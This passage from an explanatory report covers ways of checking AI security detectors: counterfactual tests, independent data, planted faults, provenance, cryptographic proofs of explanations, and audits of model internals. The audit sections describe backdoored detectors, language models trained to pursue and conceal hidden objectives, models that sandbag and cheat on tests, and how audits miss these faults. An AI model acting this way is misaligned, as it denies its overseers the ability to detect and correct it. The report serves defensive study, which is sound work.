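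| Provenance | Records of the model and its data | A match or a mismatch | Swapped or altered files | Faults that predate the records |
| Cryptographic proof | A fixed model and an explanation | A valid or invalid proof | Forged explanations | Faults in the model or the method |
| Examining internals | Weights and activations | Suspected behaviours | Some hidden behaviours | Behaviours planted or learned in less visible ways |

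### Predicting the effect of a change

An explanation implies a prediction about what the detector would do if the input were different, and anyone who can run the detector can test it:

1. Choose a feature that the explanation names.
2. Write down the score that the explanation implies for the same event without that feature.
3. Change only that feature and run the detector again.
4. Compare the new score with the prediction.

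In the earlier Shapley example, an event with many failed logins and an unusual port scored 0.9. The failed logins had a share of 0.55 and the port a share of 0.25. An analyst would naturally expect the score to fall by 0.25, to 0.65, if the same event used an ordinary port. A second detector had different scores but exactly the same explanation, and the test separates the two:

| Change to the event | Predicted score | Original detector | Second detector |
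|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary port | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Few failed logins | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

The predictions are right for the second detector, which adds the effects of the two features. They are 0.15 too high for the original detector, in which each feature strengthens the other's effect. The SHAP values are correct, because a Shapley value is an average over orderings, but the analyst now knows not to use them as forecasts.

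As a control, the analyst can also change a feature that the explanation ranks low. If the score moves as much as it did for a high-ranked feature, the ranking has little value for this event. The altered event should also be possible in real traffic. Replaying the connection with the change on a test network is safer than editing one number in a record, because the replay also changes related measurements.

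*Would this change your answer?* describes software that runs such tests on language models. The software collects 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigating model picks out unexpected behaviour, then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, the investigating model attributed a coding error to misleading parameter names. If that is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. The researchers treat only the measured results as ground truth because many of the written explanations probably omit important details or are partly wrong.

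Thirty responses give a fairly coarse measurement. If a language model dismisses an alarm in half of 30 runs, an edit has to shift that share by about 25 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

This check works only for features that a tester thinks to change. It would not expose the backdoor in detector B unless the tester added the secret marker to the event.

### Testing on independent data

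An organisation can test a detector on independent data without suspecting any particular feature. It runs the detector on labelled cases that the supplier has not seen, taken from other machines, another period and preferably another organisation. This gives an error rate for conditions closer to real use. Tests like this exposed the weaknesses of the COVID-19 detectors and of Bouke and colleagues' intrusion detectors.

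The number of attacks in a test limits how precisely the test can measure a detector's detection rate. If a detector catches 90 of 100 attacks, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. The overall figure can also hide a complete failure on one type of attack. If the test includes ten attacks of each of ten types, a detector can miss one type entirely and still score 90%, so the results need a breakdown by type.

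Good results can become outdated when an organisation changes its software or attackers change their methods. Operators can watch for this by tracking the inputs, the scores, the number of alarms and the share of investigated alarms that prove true. But the number of alarms is a poor guide to missed attacks. If a detector in Axelsson's installation raised an average of 100 false alarms and two true ones a day, random variation alone would move the total by up to about 20 on most days. Analysts would notice at once if new backup software doubled the false alarms, but they would not notice if the detector stopped catching intrusions altogether, because the average would only fall from 102 to 100.

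The organisation could regularly stage harmless test attacks and see whether the detector raises an alarm. It would learn less by checking a random sample of the events that raised no alarm. If the detector missed two intrusions among 100,000 events each day, a daily sample of 1,000 would include one only about once in 50 days. The test attacks would still not reveal a backdoor unless one of them happened to contain the trigger.

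### Planting faults in the operator's work

The same idea can test the people who use the detector. Airport security software, for example, inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and records whether the screener reports them. A security centre could run a similar trial:

1. A specialist prepares faulty outputs with known answers, such as a false alarm with a convincing explanation or a verdict that rests on an irrelevant address.
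2. Software mixes them into the normal queue, rarely enough that analysts don't start to expect them.
3. Once the analyst has decided, the software reveals the plant and cancels any response, such as disconnecting a computer.
4. The centre counts how many planted faults the analysts accepted. It also counts how many sound outputs they rejected, because someone who rejects everything would catch every fault.

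Suppose that the analysts catch all of the first 60 planted faults. Their true miss rate could still be close to 5%. If they miss each fault with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

With no misses, 3/n is a good approximation to this bound. The table gives exact bounds for several results:

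| Planted faults | Missed | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound on the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 5% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |

At one planted fault per working day, 60 trials take 12 weeks, and the supplier may update the detector before they finish. Six analysts who each get one planted fault per day would finish in two weeks, but each would face only ten faults. An analyst who catches all ten could still have a miss rate of up to 26%.

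The bound applies only to faults like the planted ones. Analysts who catch 60 verdicts based on an obviously irrelevant address may still miss one based on a subtle timing pattern, and more trials with addresses would not reveal this. Verdicts planted in the alarm queue also can't test how analysts respond to attacks that raise no alarm.

A centre could use the same method to measure what explanations contribute, by randomly hiding them for half of the planted faults. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 290 planted faults with explanations and 290 without to detect an improvement from 70% to 80% of faults caught.

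One large experiment gives reason to doubt that planted faults are also a good way to train operators. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's verdict with words highlighted by LIME, and could change their answer. They judged ten reviews this way, and later another ten. The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in each set, but participants did not know its accuracy.

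Between the two sets, 177 of the participants practised debugging the AI on eight other reviews. They corrected its highlights, said whether its verdict was right, and immediately learned how well they had done. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews in the normal way, without feedback. For the people who practised debugging, the averages changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
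| Correct final decisions | 67% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 68% | 66% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

Practice made people rely less on the AI without making them better at recognising its mistakes. This lowered their accuracy, since they would have been right 80% of the time by accepting every verdict. The researchers suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people less willing to rely on it. Half of its verdicts in the practice session were wrong, compared with a fifth in the main task. However, participants thought the AI was right about 60% of the time both before and after practising, so a lower opinion of its accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

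Some of the decline may have come from tiredness rather than debugging, since the changes in reliance did not differ significantly between people who practised debugging and those who did not. The experiment still gives a security centre good reason to keep the share of faults in training realistic, and to check afterwards that analysts haven't become more suspicious of everything.

### Tracing the model and its data

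Unlike the checks above, a provenance check covers what happened before the detector arrived. It compares the detector with records of its origin, such as the training data, any existing model the supplier started from, and later modifications. The usual tool for checking the model file itself is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so if the hash of a hospital's copy differs from the one the supplier published, the hospital has a different file from the one the supplier listed.

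A matching hash doesn't show that the listed file is safe. Reese and colleagues describe how attackers could poison an intrusion detector's training data so that it would later ignore traffic containing their trigger. If the supplier unknowingly used poisoned public data, its records would still be accurate and the hash would match. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and ready-made models that developers use. After someone discovered the poisoning, organisations could still use good records to work out which of their detectors were affected.

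If the supplier itself might be dishonest, its records are weak evidence. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, propose that a consumer protection authority pose as a customer of a company that trains models. They focus on backdoors whose trigger is a natural feature of a scene, such as racing stripes on a car, because scanners that look for a fixed pattern often miss these. The authority would proceed as follows:

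1. It gives the company a dataset known to be clean and specifies how to train the model.
2. On its own computers, it trains fewer than 30 models with the same instructions, some clean and some with backdoors.
3. It measures how far the company's model is from each clean one, based on how the models respond to selected inputs.
4. It flags the model if the median distance exceeds a threshold that best separates the authority's own clean and backdoored models.

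The authority can't check the model by retraining it and expecting an identical copy, because small numerical differences make exact repetition impractical. It can instead compare the model with several clean models, which show how much honest training varies. In the best version of the test, the distances between models often separated clean and backdoored image classifiers completely. But the test only covers a model made for the inspector, and a company that recognised the inspector could train that one honestly. A hospital that buys a finished detector usually has neither the training data nor the instructions needed for the test.

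### Proving that an explanation is genuine

A supplier that keeps its model secret could use one model for its verdicts and another, more respectable one for its explanations. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use cryptography to rule this out. Their example is a bank that refuses a loan and has a motive to hide the real reason, but the same procedure would suit a security centre that buys a detector as a service:

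1. The supplier publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It also fixes the settings of the explanation method.
2. The customer sends an event and a random number.
3. The supplier returns the verdict, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which is a small file that can confirm a calculation without exposing the secret data behind it.
4. The customer's software checks the proof.

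The customer supplies a random number because LIME's explanations depend on which altered copies it randomly draws. ExpProof determines the draws by combining the customer's number with one that the supplier committed to earlier, so the supplier can't pick a favourable set.

A valid proof shows that the committed model produced the verdict and that LIME's calculation on that same model produced the explanation. This establishes integrity but not faithfulness, because LIME's linear model can fit the detector badly even if the calculation is correct. The proof would also be valid for detector B's normal-looking explanations. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot stop a supplier from training a model to give biased verdicts with innocent-looking explanations.

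The commitment is perhaps more valuable than the explanation. If an independent auditor has examined the committed model, each valid proof shows that the supplier is still using that model.

Creating a proof for standard LIME took up to about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for 100 alarms a day would take two and a half hours of computing, but proofs for all 100,000 events in Axelsson's example would take about 104 days. The neural networks in these tests had only two layers of 16 units, so proofs for most real detectors would presumably take longer.

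### Examining a model's internals

An auditor with full access to a model can look for a hidden fault directly. The TrojAI scanners do this with weight analysis and trigger inversion, mostly to find backdoors that force a particular output. Recent audits of language models look for a wider range of behaviour, such as a secret aim or a consistent bias. Researchers test these audits on models in which they have planted the behaviour.

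In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong, and three succeeded. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent succeeded at the same task in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success, but customers rarely have a supplier's training data. The results may also be inflated, because the researchers had developed their agents on this same task.

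Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditing tools on a much larger set of 56 language models. The models had 14 different hidden behaviours, such as a subtle loyalty to one country or false citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from admitting it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded if any of the ten was right:

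| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with many generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply that the auditor began, with many generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
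| Altering activations to encourage honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. Tools that used the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but on models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

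The agent did not always reach the right conclusion from good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool found internal features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Altering activations to encourage honesty made some models report faults they did not have, and the agent then pursued these false leads. Human operators who received heatmaps had similar trouble reaching a correct diagnosis from a visible clue.

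Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would accuse a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute that included sound models. Auditors had to find out which of five language models were deliberately underperforming on tests. They classified only one of the five correctly and accused all three sound models. When they could also retrain the models, they classified two correctly. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and an opposing team had given the sound models odd habits to mislead the auditors. But a hospital could hardly rely on an audit with results like these to clear a detector.

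Success also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give 61 small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but tools for reading the models' internals still worked much better on some models than on others. Models that acquired the quirk more realistically, as part of their normal training, were often harder to read. Tests on planted behaviour may therefore overestimate how well these tools work on faults that arise by accident.

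Good provenance records make an audit easier, because an auditor who knows which public model a supplier started from can look for what the supplier changed. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), several recent methods do this without knowing the trigger or the training data. The method of Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, needs only the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. For a token v after a text x, it calculates

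Δ(v, x) = score in the modified model − score in the original model

One check compares a model's token scores before and after further training at many points in ordinary web text, and counts which tokens most often rank among the largest increases. A model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text. On models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to only about a third of the biases, which still gives an auditor a useful start. The comparison can't reveal a fault that was already in the original model, because both versions share it.

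Another approach retrains a limited number of a model's parameters. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that this method distinguished models with a hidden behaviour from otherwise matching models without it. Two prompting techniques, similar to ones that did well in AuditBench, failed to tell the same models apart. Auditors therefore have reason to use several methods, even if one performs best on average.

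An auditor's explanation of a model needs testing, as an operator's does. In *Would this change your answer?*, AI agents predicted whether edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents that could use one of three tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that saw only the conversation. The tools' output usually contained references to both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. The researchers therefore treat causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, and recommend testing them by experiment where possible.

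### TrojAI's advice on layered defence

Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that no single safeguard is sufficient. They advise organisations to combine careful selection of training data, provenance checks, input filtering while the model is in use, ordinary cybersecurity around the model, and continuous monitoring for unusual behaviour. They also recommend that a dedicated team of testers or a certification body try to break a model before it enters a critical system, but these safeguards do not include explanations for operators.

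Layering checks helps most when they have different weaknesses. If three checks each miss 30% of faults independently, only 2.7% of faults go undetected. But if one fault in ten is of a kind that no check can detect, at least 10% will go undetected however well the checks handle the rest. For detector B, changing the port, testing on ordinary traffic and planting false alarms would all fail because none of them involves the marker. A scanner, a comparison with an earlier version or a filter that removes unusual bytes from traffic would have a better chance.

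Defenders may find a backdoor in a detector and still be unable to repair it. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely, without harming normal performance, as an unsolved problem. Existing methods can weaken a backdoor, but defenders can't be certain that none of it remains. An organisation may therefore do better to replace a compromised detector, and it needs a plan for working without one in the meantime.
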